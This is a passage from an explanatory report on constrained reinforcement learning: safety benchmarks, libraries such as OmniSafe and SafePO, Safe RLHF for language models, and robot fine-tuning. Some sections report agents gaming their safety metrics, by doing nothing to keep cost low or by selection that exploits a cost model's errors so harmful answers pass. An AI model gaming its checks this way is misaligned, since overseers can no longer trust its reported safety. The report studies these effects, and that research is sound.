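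Later studies support only part of GUARD's ranking. In CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian also stayed within the cost limit most often, and it frequently earned little reward. But Belouadah and colleagues found that it exceeded the limit on four of nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, so a Lagrangian method does not always produce a cautious policy.

### Low cost through inaction

An agent can also keep its cost low by doing very little. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports an example from MetaDrive, a driving simulator. When PPO-Lagrangian was given signals from a model that relates images to text, its catastrophe rate on the hardest setting fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. But the car had zero cost and a return below 20 in 28.6% of the new method's episodes, compared with 5.2% for ordinary PPO-Lagrangian. Part of the apparent safety gain may therefore come from cars that barely drove, though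 most of these passive episodes came from two of the ten training runs. On the easiest setting, the new method had a higher catastrophe rate than ordinary PPO-Lagrangian, 32.7% against 14.0%.

A table of average costs would not reveal that, in some episodes, the agent neither caused harm nor made progress. Reporting return and cost together for each run makes this visible, as does counting those episodes.

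### Do simulated hazards measure real harm?

A hazard in Safety Gym is a circle on the floor that a robot can drive through without damage. Ray and colleagues describe the Safety Gym environments as inspired by practical robotics problems, not as exact simulations of them. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that results from Safety-Gymnasium may not transfer to complex real-world applications, and that the suite does not fully cover the safety of people who work with machines.

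OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the suite, says that progress on safe exploration has to begin with something measurable. It calls its results preliminary and expects that developers will one day measure the safety of systems as routinely as their accuracy, perhaps with government standards based on such tests. Ji and colleagues propose transferring policies from Safety-Gymnasium to physical robots as a next step.

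Other researchers have tried to bring the tasks closer to practical use. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) replaces robots and hazards with constrained planning problems from operations research, where violating a constraint can mean breaking a requirement of the real problem.

Simulated suites can still expose a faulty algorithm. A method that cannot keep a simple simulated robot out of circles on a floor cannot be expected to protect people in a factory. Good results in simulation are harder to interpret. The race-car experiments of Wendl and colleagues and of Vignola and colleagues show that some methods can stay within a cost limit on a real machine, but they do not test whether the best algorithm in Safety-Gymnasium is also the best on hardware.

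## Which open-source toolkits implement these methods, and do they agree?

Researchers who compare constrained algorithms often take the older methods from a shared library. A poor score for CPO or PPO-Lagrangian can then come from the library's code or default settings rather than the method.

### The main libraries

OpenAI published the code for its 2019 Safety Gym experiments as Safety Starter Agents. It contains PPO, TRPO, their Lagrangian versions and CPO, according to SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents*. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *OmniSafe* that OpenAI has not updated the code since its release and that the code depends on version 1 of TensorFlow, which has been obsolete for years.

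OmniSafe is a PyTorch toolkit written to replace an earlier one. The registry on its package page has 32 entries: 13 on-policy algorithms, 6 off-policy, 4 model-based, 3 offline, and 6 that solve a modified problem, such as Sauté RL. OmniSafe runs Safety-Gymnasium's navigation and speed-limit tasks, and its Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use. The 2023 OmniSafe paper also lists the model-based methods LA-MBDA and SMBPO, but both are unticked in the project's own checklist, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, so the registry is the place to check for a particular algorithm.

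SafePO, which Ji and colleagues released with Safety-Gymnasium, has 16 algorithms, including some that train several agents together, as Safety-Gymnasium's multi-agent tasks require. SafePO keeps each algorithm in its own file, which makes the code easier to read than OmniSafe's, but OmniSafe is easier to extend because its algorithms are built from several layers of shared code. SafePO can record more than 40 internal quantities during training, including the multiplier and the terms of CPO's update.

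Zuxin Liu and colleagues, who released the DSRL datasets, also wrote two libraries, FSRL and OSRL. FSRL trains agents online and builds on Tianshou, a general reinforcement learning library. It includes CPO, FOCOPS and Lagrangian versions of PPO, TRPO, SAC and DDPG. OSRL trains them on the DSRL data, using methods that keep the policy close to recorded actions and one that treats control as sequence prediction.

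safe-control-gym comes from robotics. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a University of Toronto thesis, presents it as a suite whose algorithms range from classical control to reinforcement learning, and uses it to test constraint satisfaction, robustness and transfer. Its tasks include a pole on a cart and a small drone. Users can disturb a robot's controls, its state or its mass, which makes the suite suitable for testing what a safety filter does when its model is wrong.

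The Peking University libraries show little sign of active development. RepositoryStats' *PKU-Alignment / omnisafe* counted 189 changes to OmniSafe by February 2025, the latest about four months old. By June 2026, Ji and colleagues had not changed the Safety-Gymnasium code for more than a year. PKU-Alignment, the team behind both projects and SafePO, says it focuses on aligning large language models. OmniSafe's developers test it on Python 3.8, 3.9 and 3.10, and the newest of these reached its scheduled end of support in October 2026. Anyone who installs OmniSafe today will probably have to maintain an old Python environment or fix incompatibilities themselves.

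### One unsafe step on its way through OmniSafe

Suppose the Point robot drives into a hazard and the simulator returns a cost of 1. The cost first passes through wrappers, which are small programs between the environment and the agent. In OmniSafe (2023), these wrappers can enforce a time limit, restart finished episodes and rescale observations, rewards and costs.

If the user turns on cost rescaling, OmniSafe trains on the rescaled cost but logs the original. When a hazard with a cost of 1 occurs on 2.5% of steps, the cost has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so dividing by it turns the 1 into 6.4. The limit of 25 still means 25 unsafe steps, because the log adds up the original costs, but the same multiplier now penalises each unsafe step 6.4 times as strongly.

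An adapter can change the problem the agent has to solve. OmniSafe has one adapter for Sauté RL, which adds the remaining budget to the state, and another for Simmer, a related method that varies the budget during training. Another option ends the episode when its cost passes the limit. In OmniSafe's published results, some algorithms that end episodes this way have a cost of exactly 25.00. The program stopped the episode at that cost, so the result is not evidence that the policy had learned to avoid hazards.

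For an ordinary CMDP, OmniSafe adds each step's original cost to the episode's total and stores the possibly rescaled cost in a buffer. It logs the total when the episode finishes. If data collection stops first, the steps stay in the buffer but the total is never logged. An example in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* collects 2,048 steps at a time from a single environment. In PointGoal, each round adds two complete episodes to the log, which is very little evidence for estimating the average cost.

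OmniSafe next calculates cost advantages from the buffer. For each step it compares the cost critic's prediction with what happened:

δₜ = cₜ + γV_c(sₜ₊₁) − V_c(sₜ)

The advantage is a weighted sum of these surprises:

A_c = δₜ + (γw)δₜ₊₁ + (γw)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The number w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on recorded costs rather than the critic's predictions. Suppose the critic predicted a future cost of 8 before the unsafe step and 9 after it. At γ = 0.99, the surprise is 1 + 8.91 − 8 = 1.91. If the next surprise is −0.5 and later ones are zero, then at w = 0.95 the advantage is 1.44. The critic learns to predict 8 + 1.44 = 9.44 for the earlier state.

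The multiplier does not use the critic. OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian reads the average episode cost from the log, updates λ, and only then trains the policy, on the combined advantage

(A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ)

If standardisation is on, the buffer divides reward advantages by their standard deviation before λ is applied, but only subtracts the mean from cost advantages. λ then no longer measures reward per unit of cost. If reward advantages have a standard deviation of 0.5, a multiplier of 1 is a penalty of 0.5 per unit of cost on the original reward scale. The standard deviation changes as the agent learns, so the same λ can penalise cost heavily at one stage of training and lightly at another.

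### Why a learning rate of 0.035 can mean two things

OmniSafe's documentation gives the usual rule, which updates the multiplier to λ + η(J_c − d). But OmniSafe's code passes the gradient to whichever PyTorch optimiser the user names, so the rule holds exactly only with plain gradient descent. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* specifies Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. SafePO uses a cost limit of 25, an initial multiplier of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035.

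At a cost of 48.2, plain gradient descent with this learning rate raises λ by 0.81 in one round. Adam raises it by about 0.035, and would raise it by the same amount at a cost of 480. Adam therefore takes about 29 rounds to bring λ to 1, or 580,000 steps if each round has 20,000 steps.

Adam also averages past gradients, which adds to the delay that makes Lagrangian methods oscillate. Suppose the cost stays at 48.2 for 20 rounds and then drops to 20. Plain gradient descent lowers λ immediately, but Adam with PyTorch's default settings keeps raising it for another 15 rounds.

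The table shows what goes wrong when a setting is far from a suitable value.

| Setting | Common value | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | 25 | λ keeps rising and the agent may give up the task | λ falls to zero, leaving ordinary PPO |
| Initial multiplier | 0.001 | violations early in training | the agent learns little about the task |
| Learning rate of λ | 0.035 | λ rises too slowly to enforce the limit | cost and return oscillate |
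| Discount for cost | 0.99 | distant costs hardly count | the critic's estimates become noisy |

A run of 10 million steps has 500 rounds of 20,000 steps. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.001, the multiplier λ can reach only about 0.5 in that time, so the agent will exceed the limit throughout if the task needs a value of 1. If λ instead starts at 10 and the learning rate is 0.035, it takes about 260 rounds, or half the run, to fall to 1. At λ = 10, the reward has a weight of only 1/11 in the combined advantage.

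The discount is harder to set because OmniSafe's on-policy buffer has a single γ for reward and cost. At γ = 0.99, a cost 300 steps ahead has a weight of 5%, but it counts fully in the undiscounted total used to update the multiplier. The agent may therefore receive a growing penalty for costs that its updates barely link to the actions responsible. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the weight to 74% but also changes how the agent values reward.

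OmniSafe's documentation warns that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to the multiplier's initial value and learning rate. In the CRAX experiments, Tomilin and colleagues found that the learning algorithm's general settings mattered much more than these two. Both can be true if the multiplier's settings cause serious problems only at extreme values.

### The same algorithm in different libraries

Ji and colleagues checked SafePO by comparing it on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with Safety Starter Agents, the RL-Safety-Algorithms library and the original FOCOPS code. The table shows the return as a share of unconstrained PPO's and, in brackets, the cost as a multiple of the limit. Humanoid is the speed-limit task.

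| Task and algorithm | SafePO | Safety Starter Agents | RL-Safety-Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, CPO | 0.78 (1.10) | 0.81 (1.99) | 0.28 (2.05) |
| PointGoal, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.72 (0.91) | 0.65 (0.94) | 0.33 (0.72) |
| PointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.47 (1.50) | 0.66 (0.77) | – |
| Humanoid, CPO | 0.71 (0.01) | 0.05 (0.19) | 0.36 (0.83) |
| Humanoid, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.72 (2.38) | 0.05 (0.01) | 0.71 (0.79) |
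| Humanoid, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.72 (0.76) | 0.07 (0.09) | – |

Whether an algorithm stays within its cost limit often depends on which library implements it. The three versions of TRPO-Lagrangian all meet the limit or all exceed it on only two of the ten tasks, and the three versions of CPO do so on six. The two versions of PPO-Lagrangian match on seven tasks, and the two versions of FOCOPS on eight.

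Some of these differences are probably noise. In OmniSafe's results for PointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian has an average cost of 25.80 with a standard deviation of 34.99. An average of ten such measurements has a standard error of about 11, so two identical programs could easily produce costs as far apart as SafePO's 37.5 and Safety Starter Agents' 19.3.

On the Humanoid task, all three constrained algorithms in Safety Starter Agents reach 5% to 7% of PPO's return, while SafePO's versions reach 71% or 72%. Because all three do badly, the likely cause is something they share rather than noise. According to SourcePulse, Safety Starter Agents does not normalise observations or rewards, whereas SafePO's code does normalise observations. Without this step, learning is harder because a humanoid's sensors measure positions, speeds and forces on very different scales. The low costs in Safety Starter Agents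 are not evidence that its constraints work, since a robot that can hardly walk stays under the speed limit anyway.

In the 2019 Safety Gym study, CPO broke the cost limit on almost every task, but part of the excess probably came from the implementation. On the four navigation tasks in the SafePO comparison, the 2019 code has an average cost of 2.8 times the limit, compared with 1.5 times for SafePO's version. SafePO's version still breaks the limit on all four tasks, so the implementation does not explain all of the excess.

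Ji and colleagues conclude that SafePO matches or outperforms the earlier code. Their summary score divides average return by average cost, and SafePO scores best for all four algorithms. This ratio rewards an agent for staying far below the cost limit, which a CMDP does not require, and it can hide individual failures. SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian scores 0.64 overall against 0.41 for the older version, yet on PointGoal it has both a lower return and a higher cost. A better score also doesn't show that a library reproduces an algorithm faithfully. If one version of CPO has half the cost of another, at least one of them differs materially from the published method.

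### Disagreement without any constraint

In the OmniSafe paper, Ji and colleagues compared OmniSafe's versions of seven unconstrained algorithms with those in Tianshou and in Stable-Baselines3, another widely used general library. They trained on the bodies from the speed-limit tasks and ignored the cost. The table gives PPO's average return.

| Robot | OmniSafe | Tianshou | Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|---|
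| Ant | 4,296 | 2,607 | 1,781 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,507 | 6,299 | 5,075 |
| Hopper | 2,680 | 1,835 | 839 |
| Swimmer | 113 | 38 | 274 |
| Walker2d | 3,806 | 3,748 | 3,304 |

The returns on Swimmer differ by a factor of seven, and no library is best on every robot. One cause is that Stable-Baselines3 is tuned separately for each robot, while OmniSafe uses the same settings for all of them. SAC's results are much closer, with OmniSafe and Tianshou within about 11% of each other on all six robots.

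This comparison gives some confidence in OmniSafe's basic algorithms, but it does not test the cost critic or the multiplier. It also suggests that much of the disagreement between constrained methods comes from the underlying learner. If two versions of PPO-Lagrangian are built on different versions of PPO, a gap between their results may be weak evidence about how they enforce the limit.

### Where the code departs from the formula

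Published formulas leave some choices to the programmer. For example, OmniSafe's tutorial and source code use different versions of PPO-Lagrangian. The source code combines the reward and cost advantages before PPO's clipping, while the tutorial clips only the reward part and adds the cost penalty afterwards.

For a safe action with a reward advantage of 0 and a cost advantage of −0.4, the source code removes the incentive to raise the action's probability once it has risen by 20%, at the usual clipping range. The tutorial's version keeps that incentive however far the probability rises, so a single round of updates can change the policy much more. Both versions fit the usual description of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier.

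Default settings can also favour the tasks on which researchers developed a method. The original FOCOPS code does about as well as SafePO's version on most speed-limit tasks, which the inventors of FOCOPS used in their tests. On the navigation task CarButton, its cost is 6.02 times the limit, compared with 1.21 times for SafePO's version. The original code's settings may simply not suit navigation.

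Programming errors are another cause of disagreement. OmniSafe's change log, as reproduced by Safety CLI, includes a correction to the entropy term in PPO's loss, the part that rewards random choices. PPO-Lagrangian inherits PPO's code, so such an error can also affect constrained results. A paper that names the library but not the version and settings may therefore not give enough information to repeat its experiments.

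### Toolkits for graphics processors

OmniSafe speeds up training by running several copies of the agent and averaging their gradients, but most of its tasks still run on CPUs. Safety-Gymnasium includes Safety-DexterousHands, in which two robot hands throw and catch a ball while the agent must keep certain finger joints within a narrow range. Safety-DexterousHands uses Isaac Gym, a GPU simulator that Nvidia has since replaced with Isaac Lab. CRAX is newer and much faster than Safety-Gymnasium.

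A Lagrangian method written for ordinary processors may not work on such a simulator without changes. If a round of 20,480 steps is split among 4,096 simulated robots, each robot takes only five steps. OmniSafe's code restarts every environment at the beginning of a round and logs only complete episodes, so no 1,000-step episode would ever finish and there would be no episode cost for updating the multiplier. The code has to let episodes continue from one round to the next, or estimate the episode cost in another way.

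The toolkits' interfaces also differ. Environments in MASA, another Python toolkit for safe reinforcement learning, return five values per step, none of which is a separate cost. OmniSafe expects six, including the cost, so moving a task between the two requires a converter.

### What to choose today

OmniSafe is still the most practical starting point for comparing a new method with many older ones, because it covers the most families of algorithms. SafePO is better for studying or modifying a single algorithm. Running an important baseline in both libraries before publishing is worth the small effort, because it can show whether a result depends on the library. CRAX makes it practical to train ten or twenty runs per method, and OSRL suits work on logged data.

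An engineer can use OmniSafe for a prototype, but a product should not depend on a library with so little recent maintenance. It is usually safer to add a cost critic and a multiplier to a general library that the team already uses. OmniSafe's multiplier class is short enough to serve as a template, and its documentation explains how to attach it to other policy-gradient algorithms. If the system has a reliable physical model and must never violate a limit, safe-control-gym is a better starting point than any of the Lagrangian libraries, because it also covers control methods that use such a model.

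Setting the cost limit to 1,000 in PointGoal is a simple test that catches many errors in a new implementation. The cost cannot exceed 1,000 there, so the multiplier should fall to zero and the agent should perform like ordinary PPO. The team should also count unsafe events with separate code that reads the original signal from the simulator or sensors. Otherwise a faulty wrapper could leave violations out of both the multiplier's updates and the final report.

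## What happens when the cost function must itself be learned?

A constrained agent limits the cost that its designer measures, which may not be the harm that matters. In level 1 of PointGoal, for example, hitting the vase adds no cost, so a policy that knocks it over in every episode can still satisfy the cost limit, even if the vase's owner cares about it.

### Do constraints only move the problem?

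In the Safety Gym paper, Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that the hard part of making an agent safe is specifying what people want. Critics argue that a designer who can write a wrong reward can also write a wrong cost, so constraints move the problem to the cost function without solving it.

Ray and colleagues argue that the methods for learning a reward from human judgements can also learn a cost. They conjecture that separating "dos" from "don'ts" makes safety requirements easier to learn and reuse. For example, a reward for assembling one product is little help in learning to assemble another, but a cost for striking a human is relevant to both. They took every cost in their experiments from the simulator, so they did not test this conjecture.

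### Safe RLHF

Language models need a learned cost because nobody can write a formula for harmful text. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers with a high predicted reward. But people have to weigh both helpfulness and harm in a single comparison. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so people may disagree about which is better.

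Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two questions and treated harm as a cost. The language model is the policy, the prompt is the state and a complete answer is a single action. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Crowdworkers label each answer safe or unsafe. An answer is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. The crowdworkers also rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
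2. A reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings. It predicts that people will find answer A more helpful than answer B with probability σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).
3. A cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings in the same way. It also learns from the safety labels, by treating σ(C(A)) as the probability that answer A is unsafe.
4. PPO-Lagrangian fine-tunes the language model to maximise the average of R while keeping the average of C within a limit.

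The safety labels in the third step give the limit a meaning by placing zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. Rankings determine only the differences between costs, so adding 10 to every cost would leave all the predicted rankings unchanged but could make a limit of zero impossible to meet. If A has a cost of 1.5 and B has a cost of −0.5, the model predicts an 88% probability that A is the more harmful answer, an 82% probability that A is unsafe, and a 38% probability that B is unsafe.

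In 2023, Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this procedure to Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training set. The share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the final model more helpful. In comparisons by GPT-4, fixed penalties did worse at all seven weights tested, from 0.01 to 100. Crowdworkers also agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time, respectively) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%).

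These results support the claim that an agent can learn a useful cost from people, because people, not just the cost model, judged the final answers. However, a cost model trained on data from all three rounds still misclassified about one answer in seven.

### What the average promises about one answer

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as C ≤ 0 for every answer to every prompt. They replaced it with a limit on the average value of C because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the stricter version.

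A limit on the average learned cost is weaker than an average limit in PointGoal, because a learned cost can be negative, letting safe answers offset harmful ones. If nine answers cost −3 each and a tenth costs 20, the average is −0.7, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem safety compensation. The limit also does not cap the share of harmful answers. If 90% of answers cost 1 each and the other 10% cost −9 each, the average is zero.

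When costs cannot be negative, a limit on the average also caps how often large costs occur, as it does for unsafe steps. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that such a limit guarantees little more than this. If the average may not exceed 0.1, then for any share below 10% there is a case where that share of examples has a cost above 1 and the average still meets the limit.

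The constraint therefore doesn't guarantee that the answer to any single prompt is safe. The average also depends on the mix of prompts in training, so a user who asks mostly dangerous questions may receive many more harmful answers than the average suggests. The 2.45% figure is a measurement on one set of prompts, not a limit guaranteed by the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee of meeting even its average limit, and proposes a version whose constraint holds with high probability.

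### Newer ways to constrain fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on new data can undo its earlier safety training, even when the new data are harmless. Entesari and Fazlyab limit how many safety examples this affects. For each of 5,000 recorded safe answers, they measure the degradation Δ, which is the fall in the log-probability that the model assigns to the answer. At most 5% of the answers may have a Δ above 0.1, a fall of about 10% in probability.

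A count of violations has no useful gradient, so the algorithm replaces it with the average of

max(0, 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1))

which is at least 1 for every violation. At these settings the expression simplifies to max(0, 10Δ), and the constraint becomes

average of max(0, Δ) ≤ 0.005

This also limits an average, but answers that become more likely can no longer offset those that become less likely. It is also stricter than the 5% rule. If every answer had a Δ of 0.01, none would exceed 0.1, but the average would be twice the limit.

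Each update changes the ordinary fine-tuning step only as much as needed to satisfy the constraint, much as a safety filter adjusts an action. Small batches make the estimates noisy, so violations can still occur. Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, using 1,000 fine-tuning examples, half of them harmful. They report that it consistently outperformed seven other defences. However, the method is supervised learning, and it constrains the probability of recorded answers, not the share of the model's own answers that are harmful. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) studies a stricter kind of supervised fine-tuning, with constraints on individual examples.

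*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that a cost model trained on rankings can give an unsafe score to an answer that people labelled safe, because it is slightly worse than another safe answer. Safe RLHF's labels reduce this error but do not eliminate it. The paper also criticises Safe RLHF's cost model for reacting to trigger words, which could penalise a harmless answer about how to kill a computer process. It proposes training the cost model only on absolute safety labels and using a fixed penalty above a threshold. The resulting guarantee applies to the learned score, so a harmful answer with a low score still counts as feasible.

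Safe RLHF also takes a lot of computation because it trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates answers. The paper also describes SafeDPO, a 2025 method that solves the constrained problem by supervised learning.

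### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction, such as "find a bed", into robot actions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, fine-tuned such a model under cost limits. They did not learn the costs. They wrote five rules by hand, and the simulator checked them:

- The robot must not get stuck or collide repeatedly in a tight corner.
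- It must not hit an obstacle that it saw earlier but can no longer see.
- It must not damage fragile objects near the one it is handling.
- It must not knock down precariously placed objects, such as a knife on the edge of a table.
- It must not touch dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove.

Each violation adds 1 to the cost. The researchers set the cost limit at 20% of the cost that FLaRe, a method that ignores safety, reached after training. They used a PPO-Lagrangian update with the same initial multiplier and learning rate as SafePO. The simulated homes came from a set of 150,000 scenes. The table shows the share of tasks completed, with the average cost per episode in brackets.

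| Method | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe | 82.2% (12.36) | 91.2% (7.08) | 60.5% (43.36) |
| FLaRe with a fixed penalty | 75.0% (4.76) | 91.8% (7.50) | 45.0% (18.19) |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% (1.85) | 92.8% (0.37) | 63.7% (8.08) |

SafeVLA reduced the total cost over the three tasks by 84% compared with FLaRe and completed slightly more of them. Training scenes mattered as much as the algorithm, because a correct cost function is of little use if the agent rarely meets the situations it describes. When the robot trained in single rooms without the dangerous features, its cost on the first task rose from 1.85 to 5.01, and it found the object only 64.5% of the time.

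The same five rules applied to three tasks with different goals, which supports the idea that "don'ts" carry over between tasks. The learned behaviour also carried over to unfamiliar places. In a separate set of 81 types of scene, including shops and hospitals, SafeVLA had an average cost of 1.0, compared with 10.5 for FLaRe. When the researchers gave the robot tasks it could not complete, SafeVLA's average cost was 2.20, compared with 71.68 for FLaRe.

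Another test provides little evidence about harms that the designers had overlooked. Borong Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to propose five new safety rules and found that SafeVLA also broke these far less often. The cost of collisions with doors, for instance, was 0.065, compared with 1.548 for FLaRe. But the original rules already covered at least 95% of the violations that each new rule identified, so training had already penalised nearly all of these events.

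The SafeVLA team also ran a trained policy on a real two-armed robot. They report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they give no violation rates. *VLSA* (2025) criticises this kind of training because nothing enforces the limits while the robot is operating.

### Learning a robot's cost from images

Outside a simulator, no program reports that a robot has come too close to a vase, so *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) estimates the danger from camera images. A model that interprets images and text rates each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. The algorithm adds up the ratings, giving closeness and contact more weight than the others, and calibrates the total against one human-style label per episode for whether anything unsafe happened.

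A critic learns a reachability value from these scores. Training maximises reward where this value indicates that the policy's action is safe, and elsewhere only moves the policy towards safer actions.

Tayal and Nambi compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA on five simulated tasks. They counted an episode as successful only if the robot reached its goal without any violation. ShieldVLA raised the success rate on every task, by 13 percentage points on average, and reduced the cost by 21% to 74%. The policies were still unreliable, with success rates between 32% and 68%.

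One task allows a direct check of the learned cost because the simulator provides the true distance to each obstacle. A simulated car succeeded in 38% of episodes at a cost of 1.13 using the true distance, compared with 32% at a cost of 1.30 using the learned score. The gap is about as large as the variation between training runs, so the learned score performed nearly as well on this task. On other tasks, it did not always beat a plain collision signal. In a cluttered room, it raised the success rate from 31% to 54% but also raised the cost from 2.80 to 6.90. Tayal and Nambi found that smaller image models gave poor scores for rare situations, and they have not yet tested the method on physical robots.

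*SafeDojo* (2026) learns its cost from recordings of simulated accidents. Its developers used 1,500 simulated episodes for each group of tasks, half of them with collisions, to train a video world model and a network that predicts the probability of contact at each step. The policy then trains inside the world model with a Lagrange multiplier. On the easier level of a benchmark, its rate of collision-free success was 8.25 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative. On the harder level, where obstacles lay along the robot's path, it only matched the strongest method that used no world model. The method also had the best average results on five tasks with a real robot arm, and the developers needed no recordings of real accidents. The cost limit is hard to interpret because it requires the 16 highest contact probabilities in an episode to average at most 0.2, which does not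 correspond to any particular number of collisions.

### Inferring constraints from behaviour

People often follow rules that they never write down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines inverse constrained reinforcement learning as the attempt to recover such rules from demonstrations. The basic idea is that an expert who passes up reward is probably following such a rule.

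Suppose a delivery worker can cross a lawn for a reward of 3, follow a path for 2 or take a long detour for 1, and always follows the path. A common model assumes that people choose a route τ with probability

P(τ) = φ(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z

where φ is 1 for permitted routes and 0 for forbidden ones, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If all routes are permitted, the worker should choose the path only 24% of the time. Forbidding the lawn raises this to 73%, so the demonstrations are evidence of a rule against crossing it. In larger problems, a neural network represents φ, and training adjusts it to make the demonstrations as likely as possible, as *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes.

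The same calculation also shows why the answer is ambiguous. Also forbidding the detour raises the probability of the path to 100%, although the worker probably avoids the detour only because it is slow. Maximum likelihood alone would forbid everything the expert never did. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers therefore look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data.

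Methods that infer constraints from demonstrations also usually assume the reward is known, because a worker who dislikes wet grass behaves like one who obeys a rule to avoid it. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that an active constraint makes the reward harder to identify. In the one-state example, the best feasible policy would be the same if the risky action earned 30 instead of 3, so no number of demonstrations would let an observer tell the two rewards apart.

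The ambiguity matters when the inferred rule is applied to another task. A robot with an urgent delivery should go around the lawn if it is forbidden, but may cross if the worker merely disliked wet grass. Both explanations fit the demonstrations, and more recordings of the same worker on the same deliveries will not show which is right. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define the set of constraints compatible with an expert's behaviour and bound how much exploration an algorithm needs to estimate costs accurately. Choosing among the explanations that remain still requires other information, such as the worker's own account.

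### When optimisation finds the errors

A cost model can be accurate on average and still fail once an agent optimises against it, because the agent looks for high-reward answers that the model accepts, and some of these will be harmful answers whose cost the model underestimates. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) measures this effect in a simple setting without training. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, a safety model discards those it classifies as unsafe, and a reward model picks the best of the rest.

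Suppose 1% of answers are harmful but pass the safety check, and the reward model scores them above every safe answer. The chance of picking a harmful one is then at least

1 − 0.99^N

which is 1% for a single answer, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. The safety model's error rate stays the same throughout. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto prove that this can happen however small the average errors of both models are, as long as harmful answers dominate among the highest scores.

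The experiment used 714 prompts intended to provoke harmful answers, with 256 answers to each. Llama Guard 3 checked the answers, the reward model from the first round of Safe RLHF ranked them, and a separate classifier judged whether the chosen answer was harmful. As the number of candidate answers per prompt rose from 1 to 256, the share of chosen answers that were harmful rose from 9.1% to 13.4%. With a different reward model, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%. The answers and safety checks were identical, so the difference came from the ranking. A designer therefore cannot judge a learned cost without considering the reward that competes with it.

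One defence is to restrict how strongly the selection favours particular answers. Let κ be the share of harmful answers among those that pass the check. The share among the chosen answers is then at most

κ + √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ))

where C is 1 for a random choice and grows as the selection becomes more concentrated. With κ = 1% and C = 2, at most 11% of the chosen answers are harmful, whatever the value of N. This defence limits the damage from the safety model's errors but does not correct them. It is also not always the better choice: with Skywork and N = 256, a method based on it chose harmful answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary selection.

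Reinforcement learning might exploit such errors more thoroughly, because each update steers the model towards answers that scored well before. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto raise this possibility for methods that adapt their search, but do not measure it. Safe RLHF offers only indirect evidence. Its cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly in the first round and 84.5% in the second, after the researchers added prompts that exposed the model's weaknesses. The decline may reflect harder prompts, a changed policy or both. Dai and colleagues collected new labels and trained a new cost model in every round, so people could correct errors that the latest policy had begun to exploit.
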